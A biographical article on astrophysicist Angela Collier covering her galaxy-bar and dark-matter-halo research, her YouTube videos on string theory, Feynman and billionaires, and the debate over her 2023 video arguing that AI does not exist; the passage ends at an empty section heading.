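# Angela Collier: astrophysicist and maker of the YouTube channel acollierastro

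## Physics training and research on galaxies, 2008 to 2021

Angela Collier is an astrophysicist who trained in the United States, published research on how dark matter shapes disc galaxies, and then left academic work. Collier's research expertise is in large computer simulations. Collier is best known for the YouTube channel acollierastro, which features long, informal videos on physics, university life and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

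### Education and posts

According to a 2021 CV, Collier held a scholarship at Morehead State University in Kentucky from 2008 and earned a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics there in 2012. Collier then taught advanced physics at P.L. Dunbar High School for a year before starting at the University of Kentucky, earning a master's degree in 2017 and a doctorate in 2019. Isaac Shlosman, who works on the dynamics of galaxies, supervised the thesis, which is about how disc galaxies exchange angular momentum with the dark matter around them. Collier also spent two summers on computational physics at national laboratories, at Thomas Jefferson in 2011 and Los Alamos in 2016.

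In 2019 Collier moved to Boulder for a postdoc (a temporary research post after the doctorate) in Ann-Marie Madigan's group at JILA, a physics institute that the University of Colorado shares with the federal standards agency. Her job included teaching graduate courses on particle dark matter and on the origin of spiral arms. In September 2021 she began a National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship worth $300,000 and due to run to 2024. That sum matches the $100,000 a year that NSF paid such fellows before raising the award to $110,000. Only part of the money was salary; the later award consists of a $75,000 stipend and a $35,000 allowance.

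The CV lists nine papers, two of which were under review at the time. Six are about bars and halos, which the rest of this section covers. The other three date from the Boulder years. One is about rotating star clusters whose stars differ in mass. Two, written with Madigan's group, are about the outer solar system, where the combined gravity of many small bodies may tilt and cluster their orbits.

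### Discs, bars and halos

A disc galaxy such as the Milky Way is a thin, rotating sheet of stars and gas. About two thirds of disc galaxies have a bar, an elongated concentration of stars across the middle that turns as a unit, according to a figure quoted in *The Response of the Inner Dark Matter Halo to Stellar Bars* (Marostica, Machado and colleagues, 2024). The disc sits inside a dark matter halo, a much larger and roughly round mass that astronomers infer only from its gravity. In Collier's models, the halo has ten times the disc's mass.

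Angular momentum is the amount of rotation a body carries. The total stays fixed, so the halo must gain whatever the disc loses. A bar moves angular momentum around because its shape is uneven, and its two ends pull on passing orbits and speed them up or slow them down. A bar must lose angular momentum to grow. As it loses angular momentum, it turns more slowly, the orbits of its stars stretch into longer, thinner loops, and the bar gets stronger.

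Halos rotate too, a little. The papers measure this with the spin parameter λ:

λ = J / (√2 × M × R × v)

Here J is the halo's angular momentum, M its mass, R its virial radius (roughly the edge of the region that has settled into equilibrium) and v the speed of a circular orbit at that radius. λ has no units. Most dark matter particles move more or less at random, so λ stays small. Simulations of the growing universe give an average of about 0.035. In Collier's spherical halos the maximum is 0.108, reached when every particle circles in the same direction. Prograde particles circle in the same direction as the disc, and retrograde particles circle in the opposite direction.

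Galaxies change over billions of years, too slowly for anyone to watch, so astrophysicists study the process with N-body simulations. In these, a computer calculates how millions of particles move under one another's gravity.

### What a spinning halo does to a bar

Most earlier simulations gave galaxies halos with no net rotation, and in those models the disc always loses angular momentum and the halo always gains it. In *Secular Damping of Stellar Bars in Spinning Dark Matter Halos*, Long, Shlosman and Heller (2014) put identical discs into halos with a spin parameter, λ, between 0 and 0.09 and simulated ten billion years of their evolution. All the bars went through buckling, an instability in which a young bar bends out of the plane of the disc, thickens into a peanut shape and weakens. The bar recovered in the halo with no spin. It grew back more slowly once λ reached about 0.03, and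 did not grow back at all at 0.06 and 0.09. Long and colleagues traced this to the halo particles near the disc. In a spinning halo, many of these particles already carry a lot of angular momentum in the disc's direction, so they can absorb little more, and some return it to the disc.

Collier took the problem on as a doctoral student. In *What Makes the Family of Barred Disc Galaxies So Rich* (2017, in print 2018), Collier, Shlosman and Heller raised the particle count to 7.2 million for the halo and 800,000 for the stars. They simulated spherical, flattened and elongated halos at up to seven spins, from 0 to 0.09. To increase a halo's spin, they reversed some retrograde particles' motion around the axis. This leaves the density and every particle's speed unchanged, so any difference between runs with the same halo shape must come from the spin.

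The spherical halos at the two extremes of spin, λ = 0 and λ = 0.09, contain the same disc. Half the dark matter particles are prograde in the non-spinning halo, and 88% are in the spinning one. Both discs form bars of about equal strength, but the bar forms faster in the spinning halo because prograde particles are the ones that can resonate with it. Their orbits keep pace with the bar's rotation, so small tugs add up instead of cancelling. The bar nears its peak after about 1.4 billion years in the spinning halo and 3.7 billion in the non-spinning one.

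In a follow-up on the same models, *Dark Matter Bars in Spinning Halos*, Collier, Shlosman and Heller (2018) measured how angular momentum moved during this early phase. They chose a period of roughly a billion years in which each disc lost the same amount, 278 in their units. They then held the galaxy's gravity fixed, followed 200,000 sample particles of each kind for 50 orbits and sorted them by frequency. Resonant orbits carried about half the total in the still halo and 88% in the spinning one. A large amount of angular momentum also moved within the spinning halo. Some of its resonances gained 589 units while others lost 341, which means the inner halo, within about 10 kiloparsecs of the centre (some 33,000 light years), was passing angular momentum to the halo farther out.

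Both bars then buckle. In the still halo, the bar weakens but keeps losing angular momentum to the dark matter. By the end of the run it has regained its old strength and turns about half as fast as it did at first. In the spinning halo, the bar nearly vanishes. The usual measure of bar strength compares the two-ended part of the disc's mass distribution with the total, so a perfectly round disc scores zero. On this measure the bar falls from about 0.45 to below 0.1, leaving a faint oval. For a while the inner halo returns angular momentum to the bar, which makes the orbits of its stars rounder and weakens it further. The exchange then nearly stops, and the remnant ends up turning only 5 to 20% slower than the bar did at the start.

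Collier and colleagues tested whether the halo's spin was responsible by changing it partway through a simulation. When they spun up a non-rotating halo at 8 billion years, the bar stopped growing and began to decay slowly. When they spun it up at 4.5 billion years, just as the bar was buckling, the bar almost dissolved within a billion years. When they stopped a spinning halo, a strong bar appeared. These are the paper's most persuasive results because they show the effect starting and stopping in the same galaxy.

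They also complicate the paper's explanation of why the bar fails to re-form, which is that a dissolving bar releases stars with large random speeds, and a disc "heated" in this way resists forming a new bar. The same heated disc grew a strong bar once its halo stopped rotating, so heat can't be the whole explanation. The paper concludes that halo spin and buckling together damage the bar.

Over ten billion years, the halo with λ = 0.015 increased its angular momentum by 14.5%, and the halo with λ = 0.09 by 0.48%. The paper describes this as the faster halo absorbing about thirty times less angular momentum. But the percentages are relative to each halo's initial angular momentum, and the faster halo started with six times as much, so the absolute difference is still large but closer to a factor of five.

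### The bar in the dark matter

A stellar bar's gravity also traps some of the halo's dark matter particles, which form a second, weaker bar aligned with the first. Collier and colleagues found that halo spin strongly affects this dark matter bar. As spin increased from λ = 0 to λ = 0.09, the dark matter bar's peak strength rose by a factor of about 3.4, while the stellar bar's peak strength stayed the same. The dark matter bar's mass rose from 12% of the stellar bar's mass to 42%.

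The share of prograde particles less than doubles over that range, so it can't account for all of the increase. Collier and colleagues attribute the rest to geometry. Stars are confined to a thin disc, but halo orbits reach well above and below it, and the bar can trap many more of these high orbits when the halo spins.

Some earlier simulations had suggested that fast-spinning halos are unstable and form bars on their own, which would have undermined the paper's result. To check this, the team simulated halos with no disc, up to the maximum λ of 0.108, and found no bar after ten billion years. The result also conflicted with a 2016 study by Petersen and colleagues, who had concluded that halo spin makes no difference to stellar bars. Their simulations went only up to λ = 0.03 and covered only the first four billion years. Where the two sets of models overlap, they agree on the mass of the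 dark matter bar, so the conflict is mostly due to the different ranges the teams explored.

### Halos that rotate against the disc

The natural guess was that a bar would stall in a counter-rotating halo. Retrograde particles pass the bar too quickly to resonate with it, so the halo should behave as if it were rigid and take up no angular momentum.

In *Stellar Bars in Counter-Rotating Dark Matter Halos*, Collier, Shlosman and Heller (2019) simulated the same disc in halos with spin parameters down to λ = −0.09, where a negative value means that the halo rotates against the disc. The bars formed late but kept growing until the end of the simulation, when their lengths were within about 20% of that of the bar in a non-rotating halo. In the λ = −0.09 model, only 12% of halo orbits initially went in the same direction as the disc, yet late in the simulation resonances carried 53% of the angular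 momentum that the disc lost.

The explanation is a process the paper calls orbit reversal. The bar's pull can slow a retrograde particle, stop it and turn it around, after which the particle is prograde and the bar can trap it. The paper follows two particles through this process. In the inner part of the λ = −0.09 halo, the ratio of prograde to retrograde orbits rose from 0.12 to 0.31. In the non-rotating halo, it rose only from 1.0 to 1.08. Reversal affects so little of the halo that λ hardly changes, which is one reason a single number for a whole halo can be misleading.

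Between 8 and 9 billion years, the disc in the λ = −0.09 halo lost nearly three times as much angular momentum as the disc in the non-rotating halo, but its outer parts absorbed only 7% of what was lost, compared with 36% in the non-rotating halo. Because the outer disc gained less angular momentum, it did not spread, and its spiral arms faded.

Collier and Madigan (2021), in *The Coupling of Galactic Dark Matter Halos with Stellar Bars*, extended the comparison to the extremes, with one halo entirely retrograde, one evenly mixed and one entirely prograde. They also explained how the bar traps prograde orbits. A prograde orbit resembles an oval that slowly swivels at nearly the same rate as the bar. The bar pulls it back if it gets ahead and forward if it falls behind, so it stays trapped, rocking back and forth across the bar. A retrograde oval swivels the opposite way. The bar's pull speeds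 it through alignment and slows it when it lies crosswise, so retrograde dark matter piles up at right angles to the bar, in what the paper calls a wake.

If the pull is strong enough, the orbit reverses direction. In the mixed halo, the reversals happened where this mechanism would produce them. Retrograde particles turned prograde on average 28° behind the bar, and prograde ones turned retrograde about 37° ahead of it. Far above the disc, the reversals showed no pattern. In the fully retrograde halo, reversals driven by the bar accounted for more than half of the angular momentum that passed from the inner disc to the inner halo.

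The prograde model confirmed the older result, except that its bar buckled later. In the 2018 paper, more spin had meant earlier buckling. Here the bar peaked at 1.8 billion years, stayed strong for about five billion more, and buckled just before 8 billion. Collier and Madigan had set up their discs to delay buckling, but they also attribute the delay to trapped dark matter on tilted orbits, which increases the bar's up-and-down motion and makes the buckling gentler. Collier had argued in a single-author paper, *Violent Buckling Benefits Galactic Bars* (2019), that gentle buckling is the harmful kind. Consistent with this, the prograde bar weakened and never recovered.

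A halo with no net spin still contains both kinds of orbit, so every barred galaxy should have both a dark matter bar and a wake across it. For the Milky Way, the paper predicts that the near side of the wake extends to a galactic longitude of about 323°, which is about 37° from the galactic centre on the sky. Some candidate dark matter particles would give off radiation when they annihilate or decay, and this radiation would be easier to detect there than against the bright centre. JILA's *galaxy quest stellar bars and dark halos* (2021) presented the work to general readers as a case of dark matter interacting with stars, which in these models happens only through gravity.

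### What the models leave out, and what others found

None of these simulations includes gas. Collier and Madigan left it out to isolate how the dark matter responds to the stars. They accept that this makes their bars longer than real ones and that the results cannot be compared directly with gas-rich galaxies. The simulations in the earlier papers also omit gas, as well as the central bulge of old stars that many galaxies have. The simulated galaxies are isolated, with no mergers or infalling matter.

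Later work has filled some of these gaps. Marostica and colleagues analysed fifteen simulated galaxies that included star formation and began with gas fractions from zero to 100%. Dark matter bars still formed, and their strength had a correlation of 0.94 with that of the stellar bars. But the discs that began with the most gas formed weak stellar bars and almost no dark matter bars. Dark matter bars can therefore form in galaxies with gas, though probably not in all of them. The models varied gas and halo shape but not spin, so they do not test Collier's main claim. *Evolution of Stellar Bars in Spinning Dark Matter Halos and Stellar Bulges* (2023) added bulges of up to a quarter of the galaxy's stellar mass to halos with the same range of λ. The bulges changed the timing of the bar and its buckling but contributed little to the exchange of angular momentum.

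Later work also supports the contrast between the two directions of rotation. In *The Formation of Bars and Warps in Rotating Halos* (2023), a co-rotating halo formed a dark matter bar more readily, which slowed the growth and braking of the stellar bar. The stellar bar in the counter-rotating halo grew the most after forming. *Effects of Halo Spin on Bar Formation in Disk Galaxies* (2024), which extends the range of λ to 0.16 in both directions, cites a proposal that orbit reversal is key to how counter-rotating halos absorb angular momentum.

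The main dispute is over whether halo spin stops bars from growing. Kataria and Shen (2022), in *Effects of Inner Halo Angular Momentum on the Peanut/X-shapes of Bars*, agreed that prograde spin makes bars form sooner, but found that the bars kept growing afterwards regardless of spin. The exception was a halo in which every orbit within 80 kiloparsecs was prograde, which suppressed the bar, as Collier had reported.

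Much of this disagreement may arise because λ describes the whole halo, while only the inner part affects the bar. Collier's halos had the same proportion of prograde orbits at every radius, so a high λ always meant a fast-rotating inner halo. A different arrangement of orbits could give the same λ with a slowly rotating inner halo. Collier and colleagues had recognized this problem. They estimated that only dark matter within about 30 kiloparsecs takes part in the exchange, and they left other arrangements to future work. The safest reading is that a strongly prograde *inner* halo suppresses bars. Nobody knows how many real galaxies have one, because the rotation of dark matter can't be measured directly.

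That uncertainty limits the 2021 paper's broader claim that halo orbits alone can determine whether identical discs become barred or unbarred spirals. Bars came close to dissolving when the halo's spin, λ, was above about 0.06. In the distribution of spins that the papers use, about one halo in seven exceeds 0.06, and only about 3% exceed 0.09, the value in the worked example. About a third of disc galaxies have no bar. Even if every halo above 0.06 rotated in the same direction as its disc, spin would explain fewer than half of these unbarred galaxies.

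Observations offer a more direct test. The 2018 paper predicts that in halos with a λ above about 0.035, which make up at least half of all halos, bars should be "slow", meaning short for how fast they turn, and should lack the dust lanes that run along many real bars. Observers have classed the great majority of bars as fast. Collier and Madigan acknowledge this and point to a 2020 survey that found 7 slow bars among 18 galaxies, which is closer to the prediction but comes from a very small sample.

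## From research posts to YouTube: the channel's rise, style and subjects

Collier had been explaining astronomy to the public for years before she did it on YouTube. According to her CV, she worked at the University of Kentucky's student observatory from 2014 to 2019, hosting observing nights and offering research projects to undergraduates and high school students. In August 2015 she gave the first of five public talks at the university, on finding one's way around the galaxy. Later talks covered the hunt for an undiscovered planet, the smallest stars and how to become an astronomer. In Colorado she spoke at a planetarium and to local astronomy clubs, and in the summer of 2020 she taught an undergraduate course on the search for life in the universe. Her talk to the Longmont Astronomical Society in August 2021 was called "Dark Matter and Why We Need It". She later covered both dark matter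 and aliens on the channel.

In 2021, Collier spoke at the European Astronomical Society's meeting about supporting first-generation graduate students in astronomy.

### Leaving academia

The fellowship that began in September 2021 is the last research post on Collier's CV. Iliana De Larkin says in *The Adjunct Problem*, an interview with Collier for the podcast *The Career Adjunct*, that Collier worked briefly as an adjunct (a university teacher hired on short contracts, usually course by course) before leaving academia.

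There is no record of when or why she left, or whether she completed the fellowship. The order of events doesn't establish that a bad time as an adjunct was the reason, though that would be the obvious explanation. She had at least looked at other kinds of work. Her CV lists a summit for postdocs and industry in 2019 and, in May 2021, machine learning training at the Erdős Institute, which helps people with doctorates find jobs outside universities. It is unclear whether YouTube is now her full-time job.

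Adjuncts are cheap for a university, and although they may teach the same courses as permanent staff, a department can drop them by not offering them a course next term. Collier made a long video about this "adjunct problem", and she discussed with De Larkin what is wrong with the system and how to reform it. By then she had left that system and had a popular channel, so she could criticise it without risking next term's courses.

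### The string theory video

In spring 2023 Collier released "string theory lied to us and now science communication is hard", the video that brought her to many physicists' attention. String theory proposes that the particles of nature are tiny vibrating strings. Its main attraction is that it might unite gravity with quantum mechanics, which nobody has yet done, and popular books have long presented it as the likely "theory of everything".

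Collier's argument is about those books and the few celebrity physicists who wrote them. They told the public that string theory was close to explaining the universe and that the big results would arrive in about a decade. They kept making this promise as the decades went by, so Collier repeats it through the video as a running joke. The results didn't come. The theory's distinctive effects should show up at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator, can reach, so nobody has been able to test for them. The physicists went on promoting the theory without admitting this failure. The harm spread beyond string theory, because people who have heard one theory oversold for years have less reason to believe the next physicist who comes to them with a discovery.

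Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, called the video "as hilarious as it is brilliant" in a blog post named after it, *string theory lied to us and now science communication is hard*. His praise was predictable, since he has criticised string theory for about two decades, but he had never heard of Collier before. The cosmologist Peter Coles, who writes as telescoper, came across the video through Woit's blog. In *String theory lied to us and now science communication is hard…* (2023), he found it a bit long for what it had to say but well worth watching to the end. He thought the most important point was that hype about string theory had added to public distrust of science and the media.

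That last step is the hardest to prove, since distrust of science has many other causes. The best illustration is a comment on Woit's blog from someone who had read a popular book on superstrings as an engineering student. The commenter finished it fairly sure that the theory was true and that the LHC would find supersymmetry, a set of extra particles that string theorists generally expect. The commenter later gathered from the blog that physicists themselves had put the chance at more like 10%. This is one person's memory, but it shows how a reader can be badly misinformed about what experts think.

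Viewers have disagreed about whom Collier is accusing. Some think she is criticizing the media coverage, and point out that she still supports string theory researchers. Others reply that she names particular physicists and blames them for the hype. The second reading is closer to her argument, because physicists made the promises. But a physicist can do honest research on string theory and still oversell it to the public, and Collier objects only to the overselling. A viewer in a forum thread headed *Dr. Angela Collier plays the Binding of Isaac* thought that every field has this problem, medicine notoriously so, but considered an enthusiast who exaggerates by accident less to blame than a researcher who knows the subject.

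Coles guessed that string theorists would not appreciate the video. Defenders of string theory usually answer the charge that it can't be tested by pointing to the energies involved. Rival theories of quantum gravity face the same obstacle, and mathematical consistency can rule out some possibilities without experiments. String theory, for instance, works only in certain numbers of dimensions. That is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but it doesn't answer Collier's criticism, because anyone who knew that the tests were so far out of reach should not have promised results in ten years.

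### The game on the screen, and other matters of style

Collier plays the video game *The Binding of Isaac: Rebirth* while she explains all this. Coles found "the silly game" very irritating. A viewer in the *Dr. Angela Collier plays the Binding of Isaac* thread sarcastically called it "not distracting at all" and gave up after a few minutes.

The former engineering student who commented on Woit's blog defended the game as a normal way to talk to an audience online. People who stream games talk as they play, so viewers can follow their thinking as it happens, including their doubts. The commenter cited Hikaru Nakamura, then the second-ranked chess player in the world, who had recorded "confessionals" about his positions during tournament games. In the commenter's view, critics who complained about inaccuracies wanted a polished, peer-reviewed paper, which is the last stage of thinking about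 something rather than the first. The comparison fits the tone of Collier's videos but understates the preparation behind some of them, as the Feynman video shows.

Chris Thomson, recommending the channel for Canada's Perimeter Institute in 2026, described Collier as talking straight to the camera, with dry humour and plenty of quick cuts, for anything from 20 minutes to two hours. Some videos run much longer. One about how the series *Star Trek: Picard* ruins Star Trek lasts three hours and 48 minutes, and Collier wears a Starfleet uniform for it. The titles are often conversational and in lower case, such as "physicists don't know how planes work".

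In *like Angela Collier*, an episode of their podcast *How To Make A Science Video*, Simon Clark and Sophie Ward credited the channel's rapid growth over the previous year to an "engaging, unique style". The level at which Collier pitches her videos probably helped too. In *Channel reccomendation*, a forum post, a fan complains that other physics channels are sensational, conspiratorial, too basic or so close to a university course that they overwhelm anyone without a master's degree. The fan's favourite Collier videos explain dark matter, antimatter and "relativistic mass" (the idea that an object gets heavier as it speeds up), and the fan also liked how she handles the treatment of women in science. Some of her videos are about how people learn physics. *Angela Collier, Anne L'Huillier and Jacob Barandes on Physics*, a blog post from November 2024, praised one about the kinds of problem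 that students learn to solve, which was her second video in about a week.

### Trusting the wrong expert

Many of Collier's best-known videos, like the one on string theory, deal with the problem that most people can't check what a physicist tells them, so they go by reputation. An early video was about crackpots, people who write to physicists claiming to have overturned the subject. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who wrote a joke scoring system for such people called the Crackpot Index, liked it even better than the string theory video, especially her answer to the question "but what if they're right?". By July 2024 Collier had also made "harvard & aliens & crackpots: a disambiguation of Avi Loeb", about a Harvard astrophysicist known for arguing that objects from outside the solar system may be alien technology. Loeb's position at Harvard makes him harder to ignore than a crackpot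 with no credentials.

"Gell-Mann Amnesia and Michio Kaku" takes its name from a term that the novelist Michael Crichton coined, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, for a habit of newspaper readers. They see that an article on a subject they know well is full of mistakes, then trust the next article, on a subject they know nothing about. Kaku is a string theorist and one of the most familiar physicists on American television. The problem is worse for most of his audience, because they never had the expertise to catch the first mistake. Woit recommended Collier's video as "the exact opposite" of something featuring Kaku that he had linked to the day before.

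Collier is kinder to the expert in her video about planes. Lord Kelvin, one of the great physicists of the nineteenth century, declared commercial flight impossible about 600 days before the Wright brothers flew. According to Thomson's summary, Collier ends up defending Kelvin and directs the lesson at the people who expected a specialist in one field to know everything about all the others.

The same test applies to Collier. In her string theory video, she guessed that the pion, a short-lived particle, was a prediction of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces. Hideki Yukawa predicted it in 1935, decades before the Standard Model existed. Baez, commenting on Woit's blog, called this the video's most cringeworthy mistake but said it didn't matter for her point. He was right, because her argument about hype doesn't depend on the pion. The errors a critic found in her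 video about Richard Feynman are harder to dismiss.

### The Feynman video

Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Most people outside physics know him for *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"*, a book of anecdotes in which he cracks safes, plays the bongos and outwits pompous people. Collier's video "the sham legacy of Richard Feynman", which she had published by November 2024, is about this popular reputation. It runs for nearly three hours, and one admirer reports that Collier spent a year reading every Feynman book on sale. She ranked the books in a shorter follow-up on a second channel.

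The word "sham" in the video's title immediately caused confusion. In *The Greatest Showman* (2024), a long discussion on the forum MetaFilter, someone who had not watched the video asked whether Feynman's Nobel Prize rested on faulty research and, if not, what the sham was. Others pointed out that Collier calls him an amazing physicist about a minute and a half in and later devotes a respectful section to his physics. The person who had asked concluded that the title was clickbait. That seems fair, since the title is harsher than the video.

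Her first complaint is that popular lists of great physicists put Feynman third, after Newton and Einstein, where almost any physicist would put James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the laws of electricity and magnetism. Collier attributes Feynman's ranking to his books, which she argues he didn't write. His Caltech colleague Robert Leighton and Leighton's son Ralph put them together from recordings of lectures and conversations. She also thinks the famous stories are almost certainly made up. Feynman told them to Ralph Leighton, a much younger man who was rather in awe of him. Hardly any of them feature the well-known physicists he worked with on the wartime atomic bomb project, which left him free to make things up.

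This matters to Collier because adults give these books to teenagers who like physics. *Dr. Angela Collier's "The Sham Legacy of Richard Feynman"* (2024) is a blog post by someone who received them as a child. A former physicist on MetaFilter recalled that in 2003 the department sent every new student a Feynman book as a welcome gift. Collier blames the books for "Feynman bros", young men who copy the womanising rebel of the anecdotes and neglect the physics. Leila McNeill (2019) had already criticised the books' sexism in *Surely You're a Creep, Mr. Feynman*. She attacked the memoir, in which Feynman insults women in bars for not sleeping with him, and the journal *Nature* for glossing over such things. Collier's video adds an account of how Feynman's image came about. She also credits him with kindness, such as writing encouraging letters to children.

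Baez recommended the video on Mastodon, though he expected viewers to hate parts of it. He hadn't known about the Leightons' role and remained unsure how much Feynman himself had shaped the books. His main objection was that Collier overlooks how openly Feynman explains the tricks he used to seem clever, which someone who only wanted to look like a genius would have kept secret.

That recommendation drew an angry letter to Baez from Michael Gottlieb, who edits the current edition of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, the textbook drawn from Feynman's Caltech course, and publishes it online. Gottlieb has an obvious stake in the matter, but many of the corrections are specific and easy to check:

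- Collier said that the course had many guest lectures. Of the book's 115 chapters, 113 come from lectures by Feynman. Matthew Sands, an instructor on the course and a coauthor of the book, gave the other two.
- She credited Robert Leighton as a coauthor and left out Sands, who worked on the second and third volumes.
- She said that the published exercises could have nothing to do with Feynman, because he was dead when they came out. That was a new edition, and Feynman and his coauthors had first published them in the 1960s.

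The two sides disagree less about who wrote the *Lectures* than the letter's tone suggests. Gottlieb concedes that Feynman didn't write the text himself, but points out that it closely follows recordings of what he said and photographs of his blackboards. It is therefore literally true that Feynman didn't write the book, but misleading to say so without adding that the explanations are his. Recordings can't establish whether his anecdotes are true, only that he told them.

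Gottlieb also objects that Collier has only speculation to support her claim that the stories are lies. Her evidence is circumstantial. It gives good reason to doubt the stories as a group, but it can't show that any particular one is false. Some of her defenders on MetaFilter make the more cautious claim that *some* of the stories can't have happened the way Feynman tells them, which is easier to defend. The letter's most serious charge is that Collier suggested Ralph Leighton's admiration for Feynman was a deliberate attempt to humiliate his own father, which Gottlieb calls an outrageous lie. Such a guess about a person's private motives would need far better evidence than the books can supply.

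To avoid Gell-Mann amnesia, viewers should let the mistakes about the *Lectures* make them more careful with the rest of the video. The mistakes weaken the central argument less, because it is about the memoirs and the fame that came from them.

### Billionaires who could have done physics

By the start of 2025 Collier had turned to people who want some of that celebrity, in "Billionaires want you to know they could have done physics". M-Marvin Ken (2025) summarizes the video's argument in *Billionaires Could be a Rare Breed of Physicist*, an opinion piece on the technology site HackerNoon. The argument is that billionaires exploit their workers but still want the public to find them clever and relatable, and that having studied physics, or claiming they could have, serves as proof of cleverness.

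Collier also reviews Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, whose hero, John Galt, is a brilliant inventor who leads the most talented people in a strike against a society that lives off them. She argues that Galt makes no sense in real life because nobody becomes a billionaire without workers.

Ken agrees with most of this but defends the billionaires, arguing that building a large company takes research-level physics and that a patent should count for something alongside a research paper. Ken also asks how anyone can call the boss bad at physics if a team of physicists and engineers lands a reusable rocket. But directing a team and doing its calculations are different skills, and Ken admits that Elon Musk did not do the work alone, which concedes much of Collier's case against Galt. Ken also fits the description of a Feynman bro, recalling in the piece that he studied physics while dreaming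 of a billion dollars and of success with women "like Richard Feynman", and failed a lot of classes.

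## Videos on AI, 2023 to 2026

Before she made videos about AI, Collier had some training in machine learning, in which a program's parameters are set by fitting it to data rather than by hand. In 2021 she attended an Erdős Institute workshop that covered machine learning, including neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. A month later she went to a summer school on statistics for astronomers at Penn State. Near the start of her 2023 video on AI, she says she isn't a specialist, then explains what physicists use machine learning for.

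By then ChatGPT had set off a wave of public excitement. It runs on a large language model, a machine learning system that trains on huge amounts of text and produces text. Because ChatGPT could chat about almost anything, many people thought it was, or was close to, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and do the range of tasks a person can.

Collier responded with "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway", an hour-long video in which she also casts the Muppets in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The video is less gloomy than its title. *For your consideration* (2024), a page of recommended videos hosted by Old Dominion University, includes a summary that first calls AI tools "helpful and cool as long as you know their limitations". The summary then lists the complaints that AI doesn't exist, that it has no "fidelity", that biased data will give biased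 results, and that nobody should use it to make decisions.

The most detailed reply came in July 2023 from a data scientist who works in lending and writes the blog A Trivial Knot. *Response to Dr. Collier on AI* agrees with much of the video but objects to several details, one of them seriously wrong in the blogger's view. The blogger had discovered Collier through her video on Gell-Mann amnesia, the tendency to trust a source on other subjects after seeing it make mistakes about one's own, and noticed the irony of now objecting to what she said about the blogger's own field.

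### Does AI exist?

Researchers use "AI" for a broad field. Machine learning is one part of it, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is one part of machine learning. Collier shows this hierarchy on screen twelve seconds into the video. The field also includes programs that don't learn, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe by following a strategy a programmer wrote. In this sense, AI has existed for decades and includes the routines that move characters in a video game.

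Collier means that the thing most people imagine when they hear "AI" doesn't exist. The blogger agrees, because most people imagine AGI, and ChatGPT isn't AGI. Professionals are no more careful with the word. According to *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*, data scientists use "AI" for whatever they are about to build and drop the term once they have built it, which makes it a marketing term.

This was a good argument in 2023, but it has become weaker. The blogger argued that ChatGPT was not general because it had been trained for one specific task, generating text like a human's. But mathematical proofs, computer programs and calculations in quantum gravity are all text, so a system that only produces text can do many different jobs if the text is good enough. People can still argue over whether the systems of 2026 count as AGI, but a viewer now learns very little about what those systems can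 do from the claim that "AI does not exist".

### Glass cats and singing raccoons

One of Collier's examples is a program that recognises cats. If you add pictures of stuffed toy cats and glass sculptures of cats to its training data so that it recognises those too, it may then label a glass beaker as a cat. The program learns only from the pictures, and nothing in them indicates that the glass is irrelevant.

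Collier presents this as a mistake only a computer would make. The blogger thinks people make similar mistakes all the time, since we also learn most of our words from examples that somebody points at, and examples alone can't show exactly what a word covers. That seems true of learning in general, but a bit too generous to the machine in the case of the beaker. A child who sees a glass cat already knows a lot about cats and glass, and the blogger accepts that machines are much worse learners than people.

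Another example is a school essay on Pocahontas, the seventeenth-century Powhatan woman whom Disney made a cartoon heroine. In Franks's retelling in *AI Doesn't Exist*, ChatGPT writes the essay quickly, but on the second page Pocahontas talks to trees and her best friend is a singing raccoon. Even a reader who has never heard of Pocahontas knows that raccoons don't sing, but ChatGPT was trained on text that included both the cartoon and the history, and it had no experience of the world to help it tell them apart.

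Franks explains the cause incorrectly. He describes a language model as a database plus a very long series of yes/no questions, for which programmers defined every possible response in advance. A language model actually generates its responses from parameters fitted to text, so it can answer questions its makers never thought of, but they can't guarantee that the answers are true.

The other examples are better. In one, a court punished lawyers for filing a document written with ChatGPT that cited six nonexistent court decisions. A 2026 model would be very unlikely to put the raccoon in the essay, but invented citations are harder to deal with because common sense can't distinguish them from real ones.

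Franks also writes software documentation and has produced about 4,500 pages over 14 years. His company built a chatbot on ChatGPT to answer questions from that documentation, and he found it better than the old search engine but sometimes glaringly wrong. This is close to what Collier means by a tool that is useful if you know its limits. Franks could spot the wrong answers because he knew the product, but a customer might not be able to.

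### Decisions about people

Collier uses skin disease as an example of bias. The same condition can look different on darker skin, and doctors learn mostly from photographs of white patients, so they may misdiagnose Black patients. A program trained on the same photographs will have the same problem. The blogger replies that humans have this failing as much as machines do, and that it is difficult to correct in both.

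That is fair, but it isn't much comfort to the patient. A hospital chain can run one badly trained program on all its patients, far more people than one badly trained doctor could see. A good overall score can also hide the problem, because a program may do poorly on a small group and still be right most of the time.

The blogger's serious objection is to Collier's claim, about 28 minutes in, that banks must have a human check each mortgage application. Collier shows an excerpt from a press release by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending. The blogger calls her claim "completely untrue". US lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected, but they can use machine learning to decide, and in many established systems no human looks at the individual application.

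According to the blogger, the press release is about explaining credit decisions to applicants. Lenders have long used "glass box" models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant, so the lender can easily see which facts counted against the applicant. They are now moving to "black box" models such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is much harder to explain. The CFPB warned lenders that they still owe applicants an explanation, even if the model is complicated. The blogger's account fits the wider law, since the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have allowed for statistical credit scoring for decades.

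So Collier was wrong to believe that applicants have this protection, but her argument is about what the rules should be. If she is right that a person ought to review these decisions, the lack of this protection is another reason to object.

A better argument against her is that human underwriters aren't obviously safer. *Response to Dr. Collier on AI* points out that they are black boxes too, and can discriminate, give inaccurate explanations or commit fraud. A lender can at least check a model's predictions against who repaid their loans.

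Later in the video, Collier imagines someone who can't open a bank account because an algorithm has matched them with a fraudster of the same name from before they were born. The blogger finds this incredibly unlikely and explains that underwriting is based on probabilities, and that often most of the people a lender declines would have repaid. But a bank deciding whether to open an account is usually worried about identity and fraud rather than repayment, so the blogger's expertise doesn't quite cover the case. And if most rejected borrowers would have repaid, many people have reason to want an explanation and someone to appeal to.

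### Jobs, songs and pictures

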